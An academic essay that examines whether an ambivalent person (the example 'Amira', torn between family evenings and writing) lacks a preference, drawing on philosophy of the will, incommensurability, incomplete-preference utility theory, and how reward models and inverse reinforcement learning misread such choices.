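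Integration comes in degrees, so one wish might still be better integrated than the other. Perhaps Amira's love of family evenings fits with her friendships, her religion and her choice of where to live, while her writing fits with very little. That would not show that she prefers the family evenings. Desires fit the rest of a person's life partly because she has built her life around them, so any wish for a new life will tend to be poorly integrated. A woman who has worked on the family farm since she was fourteen, and whose friends are all farmers, may want more than anything to leave.

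Praise and blame may also be a poor guide to what someone really wants. Rudy-Hiller imagines a second Huck, with the same cares as the first, who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in because he believes he ought to. This Huck seems blameworthy, although his action doesn't express what he cares about. Rudy-Hiller calls this "inverse enkrasia" and concludes that philosophers should stop talking about real selves when they discuss moral responsibility. To the objection that the second Huck must care a little about property or the law, Rudy-Hiller replies that a norm can influence someone through habit or social pressure even if he doesn't care about it at all. If that is possible, we can praise or blame people for actions that reveal nothing deep about them, and our admiration for the first Huck is poor evidence that his deepest desires are his real preferences.

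### Does one desire belong to her more than the other?

Most of these proposals look for a desire or judgement that is more truly Amira's own than its rivals. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) doubts that there is an inner self to which only some of a person's desires belong. His argument, from an essay first published in 2001, mainly targets Frankfurt's later view that the things a person cannot help caring about define who she is. Frankfurt thought that Agamemnon betrayed himself when he sacrificed his daughter, and that in a sense the man he had been no longer existed, so his story could not continue. Velleman replies that the story does continue, since Agamemnon survives to be murdered by his wife, and that people can abandon what they care about most and still be the same people.

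Velleman thinks the word "self" only indicates that a thought or action is directed at the person thinking or acting, as when someone cuts herself. It does not name a part of a person that governs her actions and makes her who she is. When a person calls a commitment essential to her identity, she is describing her picture of herself. If she loses the commitment, she may feel for a time that she no longer knows who she is, but she can revise the picture.

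Velleman suspects that people believe in an inner self because they would like to keep troublesome feelings outside it. His example is Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved his father and also violently hated him, but insisted that his hostile thoughts were foreign to him. Freud held that this repression made him ill because it kept the love and the hatred apart, so both continued to affect him at full strength. Velleman concludes that the Rat Man suffered from something like Frankfurt's cure for ambivalence, and that he should have accepted his hostility as part of himself. Brunning develops this suggestion and argues that the harm usually comes from how people respond to ambivalence. He makes an exception for "obstructive ambivalence", which reflects a deeper fault in a person's ability to be moved by her desires and to make decisions based on them.

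Frankfurt's answer to the comparison with the Rat Man is that wholeheartedness requires a person to take a side against the unwanted feeling, which he cannot do if he refuses to recognise that he has it. Velleman grants that Frankfurt does not recommend repression, but doubts that consciously rejecting his hatred would have been much healthier for the Rat Man. One patient's history is weak evidence that rejecting a feeling is unhealthy in general. Tess openly rejects her wish to work on family evenings, and although this leaves her annoyed with herself, it doesn't seem to be making her ill.

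Velleman's criticism weakens the idea of a hidden preference more than it weakens Frankfurt's claim that Amira has none. If she has no inner self, neither of her wishes can count as the real one by belonging to it. Frankfurt could give up the idea that people have essences and still say that she hasn't taken a side, because that is a fact about her attitude toward her desires. But he would have to accept that Tess's rejected desire is as much a part of her as the one she endorses. Saying that Tess really wants the family evening would mean only that she has sided with that desire.

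### Two desires in one person

If both wishes are Amira's, perhaps we should say that she wants both and leave it there. Some philosophers have thought this impossible. Plato divided the soul into parts to explain how a man called Leontius could want to look at some corpses and also want not to. Feldman and Hazlett argue that he did not need to. If $D(p)$ means that a person desires $p$, then

$$D(p) \wedge D(\neg p)$$

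describes someone with two desires that cannot both be satisfied, whereas

$$D(p) \wedge \neg D(p)$$

is a contradiction. Only the first is true of Leontius, or of Amira. Talk of one part of her wanting to go home and another part wanting to work is a metaphor.

Razinsky (2020), in *Defeated Ambivalence*, argues that the two attitudes are connected as well as real. One person holds both attitudes and holds them as opposed, so each is partly a response to the other. She rejects a picture on which the ambivalent person is like a block of wood that one person pushes to the left and another pushes to the right. The block has no conflict, because neither push is its own. Amira's desires to write and to be at dinner are connected, since part of what she feels at her desk is that she is writing instead of being at dinner.

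This connection allows a single action to express both attitudes. Razinsky suggests that Michelangelo may have wanted both to propose an intimate relation between God and human beings in his *Creation of Adam* and to avoid proposing it. Painting the two hands as he did could have fulfilled both wishes, even if the result left him dissatisfied. Similarly, Amira might spend a family evening reading her children a draft chapter. An observer who had to record this as a choice of A or B would miss that it expressed both attitudes.

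Razinsky thinks Frankfurt's account of ambivalence undermines itself. Frankfurt insists that an ambivalent person fully has both of the conflicting attitudes, but he also calls the person's will "unformed" and "indeterminate", and it is hard to see how someone with an unformed will fully has any attitude. Razinsky thinks this description fits only a marginal condition she calls defeated ambivalence. In a tragic choice, for example, a person might deliberate for so long that she loses her hold on both sides. She keeps thinking that she ought to act and that she ought not to, but these thoughts have become obsessive, and she may no longer be sure what either of them means.

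Amira is not in this condition. Her two desires are definite, and Razinsky's account describes them better than the word "unformed" does. But Frankfurt could reply that only the ordering of her desires is unformed. On Razinsky's account, Amira wants to be with her family and wants to write, and these wishes conflict. This leaves open whether she wants one more than the other and, if so, which.

### The best interpretation of her behaviour

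Interpretivists about the mind hold that no preference could be hidden from every possible observer. Philosophers usually count Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett among them. On their view, a person has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of her assigns to her. The interpreter considers what she does and says, and what she would do in other circumstances, and looks for beliefs and desires that make her largely reasonable. If two interpretations are equally good, interpretivists hold that there is no further fact about which is correct.

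Interpretivists differ over how serious such ties can be. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett allowed that two interpretations might even predict different behaviour, with no deeper fact to decide between them. But Lewis thought that if two conflicting interpretations satisfied every constraint perfectly, we must not yet have found all the constraints.

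An interpretivist need not class Ida, Tess and Amira together, because he has to explain much more than a year's record of their evenings, including Ida's contentment and Tess's annoyance with herself. One interpreter might say that Amira prefers her family and works out of an ambition she can't shake off, while another might say that she prefers her work and goes home out of guilt. If both made equally good sense of everything she does and would do, there would be no fact about which evening she prefers. This claim is stronger than the familiar point that a limited record of choices fits many preferences, because here the interpreters have all the evidence there could be.

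But a tie between these two interpretations would not quite give Frankfurt what he claims. Both interpreters agree that Amira prefers one of the evenings. So on either interpretation,

$$A \succ B \quad \text{or} \quad B \succ A$$

is true, although no fact determines which half of it is. Frankfurt denies both halves. To support him, an interpretivist would need a third interpretation, on which Amira has no preference between the evenings, and this would have to be better than the other two. In her case it probably is. It explains why she has regrets on both kinds of evening and why she has never made a resolution she could break, and it doesn't require a secret ambition or a secret sense of guilt. An interpretivist could therefore agree with Frankfurt about Amira without accepting his theory of the will.

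Whether he agrees depends on how much consistency he expects of people. If making sense of someone means removing as much conflict as possible, he will favour an interpretation that gives Amira a settled preference and treats the rest as noise. Razinsky accepts Davidson's idea that a person's attitudes must connect rationally, but she thinks opposition is one of the ways they connect. On her view, an interpreter who removes Amira's conflict makes less sense of her than one who keeps it.

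### Which torn people have no preference?

Feldman and Hazlett's story of Sergio, who is torn about his boyfriend David, could be true in four ways, and only one of them leaves it indeterminate whether Sergio loves David.

If his love comes and goes, there is still a fact about what he feels at any moment. If Amira were like this, she would prefer A on some Fridays and B on others, and she would lack only a preference that lasted all year.

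Sergio might instead love David for the fun they have and not for his conversation. There are then definite facts about how Sergio feels about David in each respect, but they may or may not add up to an overall preference. Many people have a rough sense of how much fun is worth how much conversation, and if Sergio does, he may have an overall preference too. Amira might value one evening for affection and the other for achievement, and have no such sense of how to trade them off.

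His love may also be steady but not very passionate, and weak feelings aren't indeterminate. Someone who slightly prefers family evenings, without much enthusiasm, still prefers them. Amira's difficulty is different because she feels strongly about both.

Even if there is no fact about whether Sergio loves David, Sergio may still have a preference about what to do. Suppose David is his only romantic prospect, and Sergio finds loneliness unbearable. He would much rather have a relationship he is ambivalent about than none. Feldman and Hazlett use this version of the story to argue that ambivalence can be better for a person than wholeheartedness. In this version, an observer who inferred from Sergio's behaviour that he preferred to stay with David would be right, but she could not conclude from this that he loved David.

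Amira is divided over the choice itself, so there is no answer of this kind for an ordinary Friday. If one of her children were ill, she would go home without hesitating, but the next week, once everyone was well, she would be as torn as before.

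## How does having no preference differ from being indifferent?

On an ordinary Friday, neither Amira nor Ida prefers one evening to the other. For Ida the two evenings are tied, and for Amira they are not. Decision theorists can state this difference exactly by starting from a weaker relation than preference. Write $X \succeq Y$ when a person likes X at least as much as Y. She prefers X to Y if $X \succeq Y$ is true and $Y \succeq X$ is false, and she is indifferent if both are true. Her preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, both are false:

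$$\text{not } (A \succeq B) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{not } (B \succeq A).$$

So Ida likes each evening at least as much as the other, while Amira likes neither evening at least as much as the other.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the children agree to do the washing-up, which makes the family evening slightly better. Call this evening A+. Both women prefer A+ to A. Ida should also prefer A+ to B, because she likes A and B equally. Amira may be as torn as before, because the washing-up was never what kept her from choosing.

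Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they usually apply it to what is better rather than to what someone prefers. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) compares a trip to Australia with a trip to South Africa, neither of which seems better. If a small discount on the Australian trip does not make it better than the South African one, the two trips were not equally good. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called the possibility of improving one option without making it better than the other "the mark of incommensurability".

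Raz's version assumes we already know that neither option is better. Without that assumption, the test could mislead us about Amira, because clean dishes wouldn't change her mind if she much preferred her work. We can check for this by improving the other option too. Let B+ be an evening's work with a pot of very good coffee. If Amira liked A at least as much as B, she would prefer A+ to B, and if she liked B at least as much as A, she would prefer B+ to A. If she has neither of these preferences, then she likes neither A nor B at least as much as the other, so her preferences are incomplete.

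This reasoning holds only if her preferences are transitive and she notices and cares about the improvements. Even if Amira did prefer A+, we could not conclude that she had been indifferent, because, as Raz pointed out, two options might be incommensurable even though any improvement to either would make it the better one.

### Scoring both sides

To see the difference, suppose we score each evening twice, once by how well it serves Amira's love of her family and once by how well it serves her love of her work. The washing-up makes A+ better than A in both respects, so A+ gets one more point on each score.

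| | Family side | Work side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the family evening | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| B, the evening's work | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| A+, the family evening without washing-up | 11 | 4 | 7.5 |

If we average the scores, A and B tie at 6.5, and A+ beats B by 7.5 to 6.5. Averaging therefore gives Amira the same preferences as Ida. Under another rule, Amira prefers an option only if both sides of her prefer it. She then prefers A+ to A, since 11 is more than 10 and 4 is more than 3. But she has no preference between B and either A or A+, because her family side favours the dinner and her work side favours the desk.

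The gap is also wide. If we raise both sides' scores for the family evening equally, the work side still scores it below B until it has gained six points and reached 9. If we lower them equally instead, the family side still scores it above B until it has lost six points and dropped to 4. Every version of the family evening between these limits is unranked against B, whereas on the averages only A itself ties with B.

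The tie at 6.5 also assumes that a point on one side is worth a point on the other. If we doubled all the work side's scores, which wouldn't change what that side prefers, the averages would be 8 for A and 11 for B. Averaging therefore requires a rate of exchange between dinners and chapters, which Amira doesn't have. The rule that both sides must agree gives the same results whatever units we use.

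### A set of utility functions

A utility function gives each option a single number. In the classical theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a person whose preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, including completeness, ranks gambles by their expected utility. No single utility function can represent Amira's preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so her evenings would be either tied or ranked.

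Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory for people like her. He thought that none of the axioms described real people accurately, but that only completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). So a person with a gap in her preferences need not be making a mistake. Aumann (1964) later published a correction under the same title because one of his theorems was false as stated, though it was true when a finite number of linear functions defined the ranking.

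The modern form of the theory uses a whole set of utility functions, $\mathcal{U}$, and requires them to agree:

$$X \succeq Y \iff u(X) \geq u(Y) \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

If the set contains one function, preferences are complete. Amira's set contains two, one for each column of the table. McCarthy and colleagues credit the general concept to a 2002 paper by the economist Efe Ok, though von Neumann and Morgenstern had envisaged something like it. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok dropped completeness but kept the other classical axioms, and showed that a set of functions can then represent a person's preferences over gambles, with each function valuing a gamble by its expected utility. Independence, one of the axioms they kept, requires that if Amira prefers A+ to A, she also prefers a coin toss between A+ and some third evening to a coin toss between A and that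 same evening. Continuity, another, rules out certain sudden jumps in the ranking. A standard continuity condition is enough for any finite list of outcomes, but McCarthy and colleagues were surprised to find that it is not always enough when the space of options is extremely large.

The representation can settle comparisons that a list of the gaps in Amira's preferences would leave open. Suppose she could split the evening, with an hour at the table and an hour at her desk, and this scored 6 on the family side and 5 on the work side. She has no preference between the split evening and A, or between the split evening and B. But she prefers a coin toss between A and B to the split evening, because the toss has a higher expected score on both sides, 7 for family and 6 for work.

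*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions economic cases in which the decision maker is a group of agents, each with their own utility function. If a family were choosing a holiday, for example, each column would belong to a different family member. But Amira is one person, and the theorem shows only that preferences with gaps of this kind can be represented as if she consulted several rankings and required them to agree, not that she is made up of separate agents.

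### What kind of gap is it?

The same two columns fit several accounts of Amira. One is that only one column gives her real scores and she doesn't know which. She would then be sure that she preferred A+ to A and unsure about everything else. But ignorance alone doesn't explain why the washing-up doesn't sway her. If she thought each column equally likely to be the true one, it would be sensible to choose A+, which has the highest average score. To explain why she still hesitates, we would have to add that she has no idea how likely each column is, or that she doesn't know how to compare their units.

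A second account is that the gap is a kind of vagueness. The philosopher John Broome defends this view of what he calls incommensurate options in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who must choose between looking after his mother and escaping to join the Free French. Leaving would clearly be better if the journey were easy and clearly worse if it were nearly hopeless, and there are borderline cases in between, as there are between red and orange. Broome analyses a vague word as a set of exact meanings, or "sharpenings", and counts a statement as definitely true if it is true on all of them.

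We can apply this to Amira by treating each possible weight for her family side as a sharpening. If the family side gets a weight of $w$ and the work side gets $1-w$, the weighted scores are

$$A = 3 + 7w, \qquad B = 9 - 5w, \qquad A^+ = 4 + 7w.$$

A beats B when $w$ is more than 1/2, and A+ beats B when $w$ is more than 5/12. If every weight from 0 to 1 is acceptable, neither is definitely better than B. But A+ beats B at every weight where A does, and at some others too. Broome takes this kind of pattern to explain why options can come closer to being better without being definitely better. It matches how small improvements feel, since the promise about the washing-up counts for something without settling the choice.

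If Amira's gap is vagueness, Frankfurt is wrong to deny that she prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. One of the three holds on every sharpening, so it is true that one of them holds. His description of her is wrong for the same reason when two interpretations of her tie.

Broome calls the alternative "hard" incommensurateness. In this case A is definitely not better than B, B is definitely not better than A, and they are definitely not equally good. This is close to Raz's view, on which the values at stake don't rank the options. Broome once argued against it using what he called the collapsing principle, which says that if Y is definitely not better than X, and it is not definitely false that X is better than Y, then X is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers to holiday in large countries but does not care how large they are.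 Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France may or may not be better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. But a similar comparison between France and China implies that France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

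Broome thinks the principle may still be true in ordinary cases. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without it. Rabinowicz doubts that we have to choose between incommensurability and vagueness, and models value relations so that some options are incommensurable and others are only vaguely comparable.

The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that neither ignorance nor vagueness explains the hardest comparisons. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) proposes that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo as artists. Neither is better, and they are not equally good, because a Mozart who lived to write another requiem would be better than the real one without being better than Michelangelo. Chang argues that they are still comparable. She starts with an artist so bad that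 Michelangelo is plainly better, then imagines improving him in small steps until he equals Mozart. If no small step can turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so that a single grain must be a heap. If "comparable" is a vague word, the small steps do not show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

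Chang argues in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that hard comparisons are not cases of vagueness, because we can settle a borderline case by decree. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can just decide to count him as bald, and nothing is left to find out. But if a teacher can't say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful and decrees that Timmy's is, the question of how they compare remains open. The argument is persuasive in Amira's case, because she could stipulate that "preferring" means giving the family side a weight of 0.6 and still be exactly as torn as before. A defender of vagueness can reply that this is because the choice matters to her and the word "bald" doesn't, but a decree also fails to settle the comparison between the finger paintings, which doesn't matter much.

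Amira could prefer one of her evenings even if they are on a par. A man may think that law and music would be equally worthy careers, or on a par, and simply want to be a musician. Chang, Broome and Raz mainly describe how options compare in value. This explains why Amira's judgement might not settle which to choose, but whether she has a preference also depends on her will. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to choose it that she did not have before. Or she can "drift", choosing an option for the reasons she already had without committing herself to it. Frankfurt's ambivalent person could likewise gain a preference by taking a side, and until then could only drift.

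### Trading down

Some philosophers think that gaps in a person's preferences are irrational because they expose her to a bad series of trades. Suppose Amira has A+ on her calendar. A colleague offers to rearrange things so that she can work instead. She has no preference between A+ and B, so she may accept. Then her sister offers to rearrange things again so that she can have A, the family evening with the washing-up. She has no preference between B and A, so she may accept this too:

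$$A^+ \rightarrow B \rightarrow A.$$

She now has A when she could have kept A+, which she prefers. No single trade was for something she liked less.

This is a version of the money-pump argument, which is usually aimed at people with circular preferences. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She trades from A to C and from C to B, then pays a small sum to get back to A. Gustafsson claims that such arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. But Amira's position is less bad than that of the person with circular preferences, who wants to make every trade, because Amira is only free to make hers and could just as well refuse.

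If she does trade on a whim, she can lose a lot. With the scores in the table, a series of swaps between B and worse and worse family evenings could take her from A+ down to an evening worth 5 and −2. Her losses would stop there, because she would prefer B to a family evening one point worse. If the work evenings got worse as well, she could lose another point with each swap, and the trades could go on forever.

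In a passage that Chang quotes, Broome says that a person who trades down in this way "necessarily does something wrong". A defender of vagueness would think so because no single weight justifies both trades. Giving up A+ for B makes sense only if $w$ is no more than 5/12, and giving up B for A makes sense only if $w$ is at least 1/2. Chang thinks that people can rationally bear such losses, because they are part of being free to change direction. Her example is someone who turns down a banking career for interior design and then goes into banking after all, on the same terms but without the annual bonus. She adds that the first choice can rule out the second, since he might have had most reason to refuse the worse banking job if he had committed himself to design.

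Amira also has a simpler defence, which is to remember what she has given up and refuse anything she likes less. After trading A+ for B, she turns down A. This rule also blocks the endless series, and it doesn't require her to rank A+ against B. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the standard arguments treat each trade as if the person thought it was her last. Looking ahead would help Amira if she could predict her own choices, because she would keep A+ if she knew she would end up with A. But since she has no preference between B and A, she may not know which she would choose, and memory is then more dependable.

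A critic can object that when Amira refuses to swap B for A, she acts like someone who prefers B, and so has completed her preferences after all. But her refusal depends on what she was offered earlier. If she had started with B and never had A+, she would have been free to accept A, so her rule doesn't give her a fixed ranking of the two evenings. The critic might answer that this is a flaw in the rule, because A+ is no longer available and should make no difference to a choice between A and B. Yet people often let past options count this way, as when someone who turned down a good offer for a house won't accept a lower one from the same buyer a week later.

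The debate is still open. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a view it attributes to people in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy such axioms. It points out that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions, and calls one assumption behind the argument for completeness "likely false". Gustafsson defends the arguments against the standard objections. The sequence shows only that Amira needs a memory or a plan to avoid trading down, not that she needs a preference between A and B.

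### Is ambivalence a gap in a ranking?

Gunnarsson's (2014) definition of ambivalence in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* closely fits the formal theory. A person who compares two courses of action in the light of all her judgements and emotions can favour one, favour the other, or find them equally worth pursuing. An ambivalent person cannot reach any of these verdicts. Both courses must also matter fundamentally to her, so a passing urge is not enough, and they must conflict inherently, meaning that one promotes values that the other undermines.

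Gunnarsson's example extends the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent works undercover in the Mafia and begins to value the life he is supposed to destroy. In Gunnarsson's version, the agent wants both to fight crime and to be a criminal, and can't reach a verdict. Amira meets every part of the definition except inherent conflict. An evening with her children doesn't undermine the value of writing, and if she had two free evenings a week, much of her difficulty would go away. Gunnarsson requires inherent conflict partly to make ambivalence as hard as possible to defend, and allows that one could call a person ambivalent without it.

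If a person's preferences are her overall verdicts, anyone who is ambivalent in Gunnarsson's sense has incomplete preferences. But if her preferences can exist before she reaches a verdict, as they do on Sripada's account of hidden cares, she may already have a preference when she is ambivalent. So even Gunnarsson's strict definition of ambivalence entails a missing preference only on some views of what a preference is.

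Preferences can be incomplete without any conflict. Someone may have no preference between a trip to Australia and one to South Africa, even after a small discount on one of them, and look forward to either. Someone else may never have compared Oslo with Lima as a place to work, and have no reason to. Gunnarsson also describes a case he calls division, in which Brasco could stop asking which life is better and pursue the two lives as separate projects, giving himself fully to each in turn. He would still have no ranking of them, but Gunnarsson counts him as wholehearted. If Brasco led both lives while still trying and failing to decide between them, he would remain ambivalent, though an observer might see him spend the same days in the same places.

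A person can also feel torn while having a complete ranking. Swindell's John, who chose his family over the priesthood, is an example. Gunnarsson, like Swindell, calls this residual ambivalence, but says such a person is no longer ambivalent in the strict sense, because he has reached a verdict. In terms of the table, John still has two columns of scores, but he has settled how much weight each gets.

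## What does a learning system infer from an ambivalent person's choices?

Someone who only watches Amira's choices cannot see that she has never reached a verdict. To infer preferences from choices, an observer has to assume something about how preferences produce choices. Designers of learning systems usually assume that a person has a score for each option and tends to choose the option with the higher score. Fitting such a model to Amira's choices gives each evening a score, whether or not she has a preference between them.

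### From choices to scores

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer works back from a person's actions to her reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumed link between her rewards and her actions a behavioural model. Most IRL methods use one of three. The simplest is that she always picks a best option. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but makes bad ones rarer:

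$$P(\text{she chooses } X) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(X)}}{\sum_Y e^{\beta Q(Y)}}.$$

Here $Q(X)$ is the total reward she can expect if she chooses X, including what comes later, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Under the remaining model, maximal causal entropy, she wants rewards but also keeps her behaviour as random as she can without giving up too much reward. This can be sensible, as when a traveller who might miss a connection takes a slow direct train, even if a route with three changes would be faster when everything went right.

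The Bradley-Terry model is the same idea as Boltzmann rationality, applied to two options at a time. If $s(X)$ is the score of X, the chance that a person picks X over Y is

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{e^{s(X)}}{e^{s(X)} + e^{s(Y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(X) - s(Y))}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

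In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use this formula to fit a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model so that the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made. They then train the chatbot on the model's scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes fitting a reward model this way as the most common method of estimating utilities from comparisons.

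If people pick X over Y in a share $p$ of comparisons, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Ida, Tess and Amira each chose the family evening in 26 weeks out of 52, so $p$ is 1/2 and the difference is zero for all three. The IRL models give the same result. One assumes that a person always picks a best option, so someone who picks both options must have two best options. On the other two models, choosing two options equally often means valuing them equally.

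As with the simple revealed-preference rule, the result is right for Ida but wrong for Tess, because the system counts her lapses as evidence of what she wants. A better behavioural model might correct this, like the IRL models researchers have built of people who give too much weight to immediate rewards. It could treat half of Tess's evenings as giving in to temptation, but Amira has no lapses for it to correct.

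An exact tie is also rarer than the example suggests. If Amira's choices were like tosses of a fair coin, she would split a year's evenings 26 to 26 only about 11% of the time. In most years the fit would show a slight lean one way. More years of data would shrink that lean, but not the one produced by her answers about the washing-up.

### How the fit invents a preference

Suppose we repeatedly ask Amira to choose between two of three options, which are the family evening (A), the evening's work (B) and the family evening without washing-up (A+). She picks A+ over A 95% of the time, with an occasional slip. Skipping the washing-up does not settle her conflict between family and work, so she picks B half the time whether the alternative is A or A+. Ida also picks A+ over A 95% of the time, but because she likes A and B equally, she picks A+ over B 95% of the time too.

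The Bradley-Terry model fits Ida perfectly if A and B score 0 and A+ scores 2.94. It cannot fit Amira, because differences between scores have to add up:

$$s(A^+) - s(A) = [s(A^+) - s(B)] + [s(B) - s(A)].$$

Her choices imply a difference of 2.94 on the left and two differences of 0 on the right. The best fit spreads the error across all three comparisons. If they are weighted equally, the fitted values are about −0.66 for A, 0 for B and 0.66 for A+.

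| Comparison | Ida's choices | Fit to Ida | Amira's choices | Fit to Amira |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 95% | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 34% |

So the fit understates the one preference Amira has and includes two she doesn't have, for A+ over B and for B over A. Asking her the same questions a million times would give the same result, because the error doesn't come from having too few answers.

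A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues explains the order. When people compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate, as the voting rule called the Borda count does. A+ wins 72.5% of its comparisons with the other two, B wins 50%, and A wins 27.5%. B ranks above A because A lost so often to A+, which is a better version of A.

This makes the ranking depend on which other options the designers included. Suppose they leave out A+ and include B+, the evening's work with very good coffee. Amira picks B+ over B 95% of the time and is torn about the other pairs. Because B now keeps losing to its better version, the fit predicts that she will choose A over B 66% of the time, even though neither she nor her choices between A and B have changed.

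The predictions also depend on how often the designers ask each question. If they ask her to compare A+ with A ten times as often as the other pairs, the predicted chance that she picks A+ over B rises from 66% to about 78%. If they never ask her to compare A+ with A, all three options tie, and the predictions no longer show her real preference for the cleaner kitchen.

Suppose a calendar assistant always books the evening with the higher score. With scores of −0.66, 0 and 0.66, it books an evening with the family whenever the children promise to wash up, and work whenever they don't. Amira would have split her evenings equally in both cases. An assistant that chose at random using the predicted percentages would come closer to that split, but its percentages would still be wrong.

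This may be harmless on a single Friday, because someone with no preference between two evenings cannot complain about getting either. But Amira is committed to keeping up both her family life and her book, and if the children reliably do the dishes, the assistant will never again schedule an evening at her desk.

### Many explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which model of how people choose is better. The Bradley-Terry model is crude, and a better model might reveal Amira's real scores, but her choices alone cannot identify that model.

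They divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, $R$, gives the value of each action in each situation. Her planner, $p$, turns those values into behaviour, and contains all her skills, biases and weaknesses. What she does in every situation is her policy, $\pi$, so

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer wants to recover $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by supposing that he already knows $\pi$ completely. He can predict everything she would ever do, and so has nothing more to learn by watching her. (In their main setting people act deterministically, but it can also imitate random choices.)

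Even then, any reward function $R$ fits, because the observer can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$. More plausible pairings can also explain the same behaviour. Tess's diary fits both a woman who wants family evenings but often gives in to the pull of work and a woman who wants to work but often gives in to guilt. The consequences can be serious. An earlier result shows that whatever an assistant with no idea of the true reward function does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

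Scientists often meet this sort of problem, and usually deal with it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any such program becomes a program for $\pi$ if we add a short step that applies the planner to the reward function. So no explanation of a person's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

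But a few lines of code are enough to turn $\pi$ into an absurd explanation. In one, she values nothing and just happens to behave as she does. In another, whatever she actually does earns a reward of 1 and her planner picks the largest immediate reward, so she never makes a mistake. In a third, whatever she actually does is penalised and her planner picks the worst option, so she never does anything right. All three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

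Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation from its mirror image. If we reverse all of a person's rewards and have her planner reverse them back, she behaves exactly as before:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

Written as a program, the theory that Tess hates her family evenings and reliably pursues what she hates takes only a little more code than the theory that she loves them, so the two are about equally simple.

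These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their main reason is that a sensible account of a person has to include a great deal of detail about her biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

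They conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Ordinary people must share some of these, because they often agree about each other's motives. One plausible assumption is that people are more annoyed with themselves after a lapse than after keeping a resolution. An observer who assumed this could infer from Tess's annoyance that she prefers A.

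The unidentifiability theorem assumes that a person has a reward function and shows that her behaviour does not reveal which one. It gives no reason to think that anyone lacks a preference, and it applies to Tess, who has one, as much as to Amira.

Amira's case raises a different problem, because every explanation on the observer's list contains a complete reward function, which ranks A above B, ranks B above A, or ranks them equally. If she neither prefers one to the other nor ranks them equally, all of these explanations are false, including the ones that predict her behaviour perfectly. For example, we could model her with rewards that rank A+ above A and A above B, and a planner that nearly always picks the better of two family evenings but tosses a coin whenever work is one of the options. This model fits all three of her percentages, which the Bradley-Terry model could not do. But we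 could reverse the ranking of A and B without changing its predictions.

More evidence about her choices can't rule out the false explanations, because they already predict those choices. A good normative assumption would help the observer find the true explanation in Tess's case, but in Amira's it would only help him pick one false explanation from the list. He would need to add explanations in which she doesn't rank A and B at all.

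If several interpretations of a person's behaviour remained tied under every proper constraint, interpretivists would conclude that what the person wants is indeterminate, not just unidentifiable. But Armstrong and Mindermann show only that ties remain when interpretations are required to be simple. An interpreter also tries to make the person reasonable, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and their theorem does not establish how many ties would remain under that assumption.

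### Errors about how she chooses

No designer will ever have a perfectly accurate behavioural model, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the rewards an observer infers. Skalse and Abate found in a mathematical analysis that inference with the three standard models is robust to some errors but highly sensitive to others. Even a mild mistake about how much a person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can make the inferred rewards very inaccurate.

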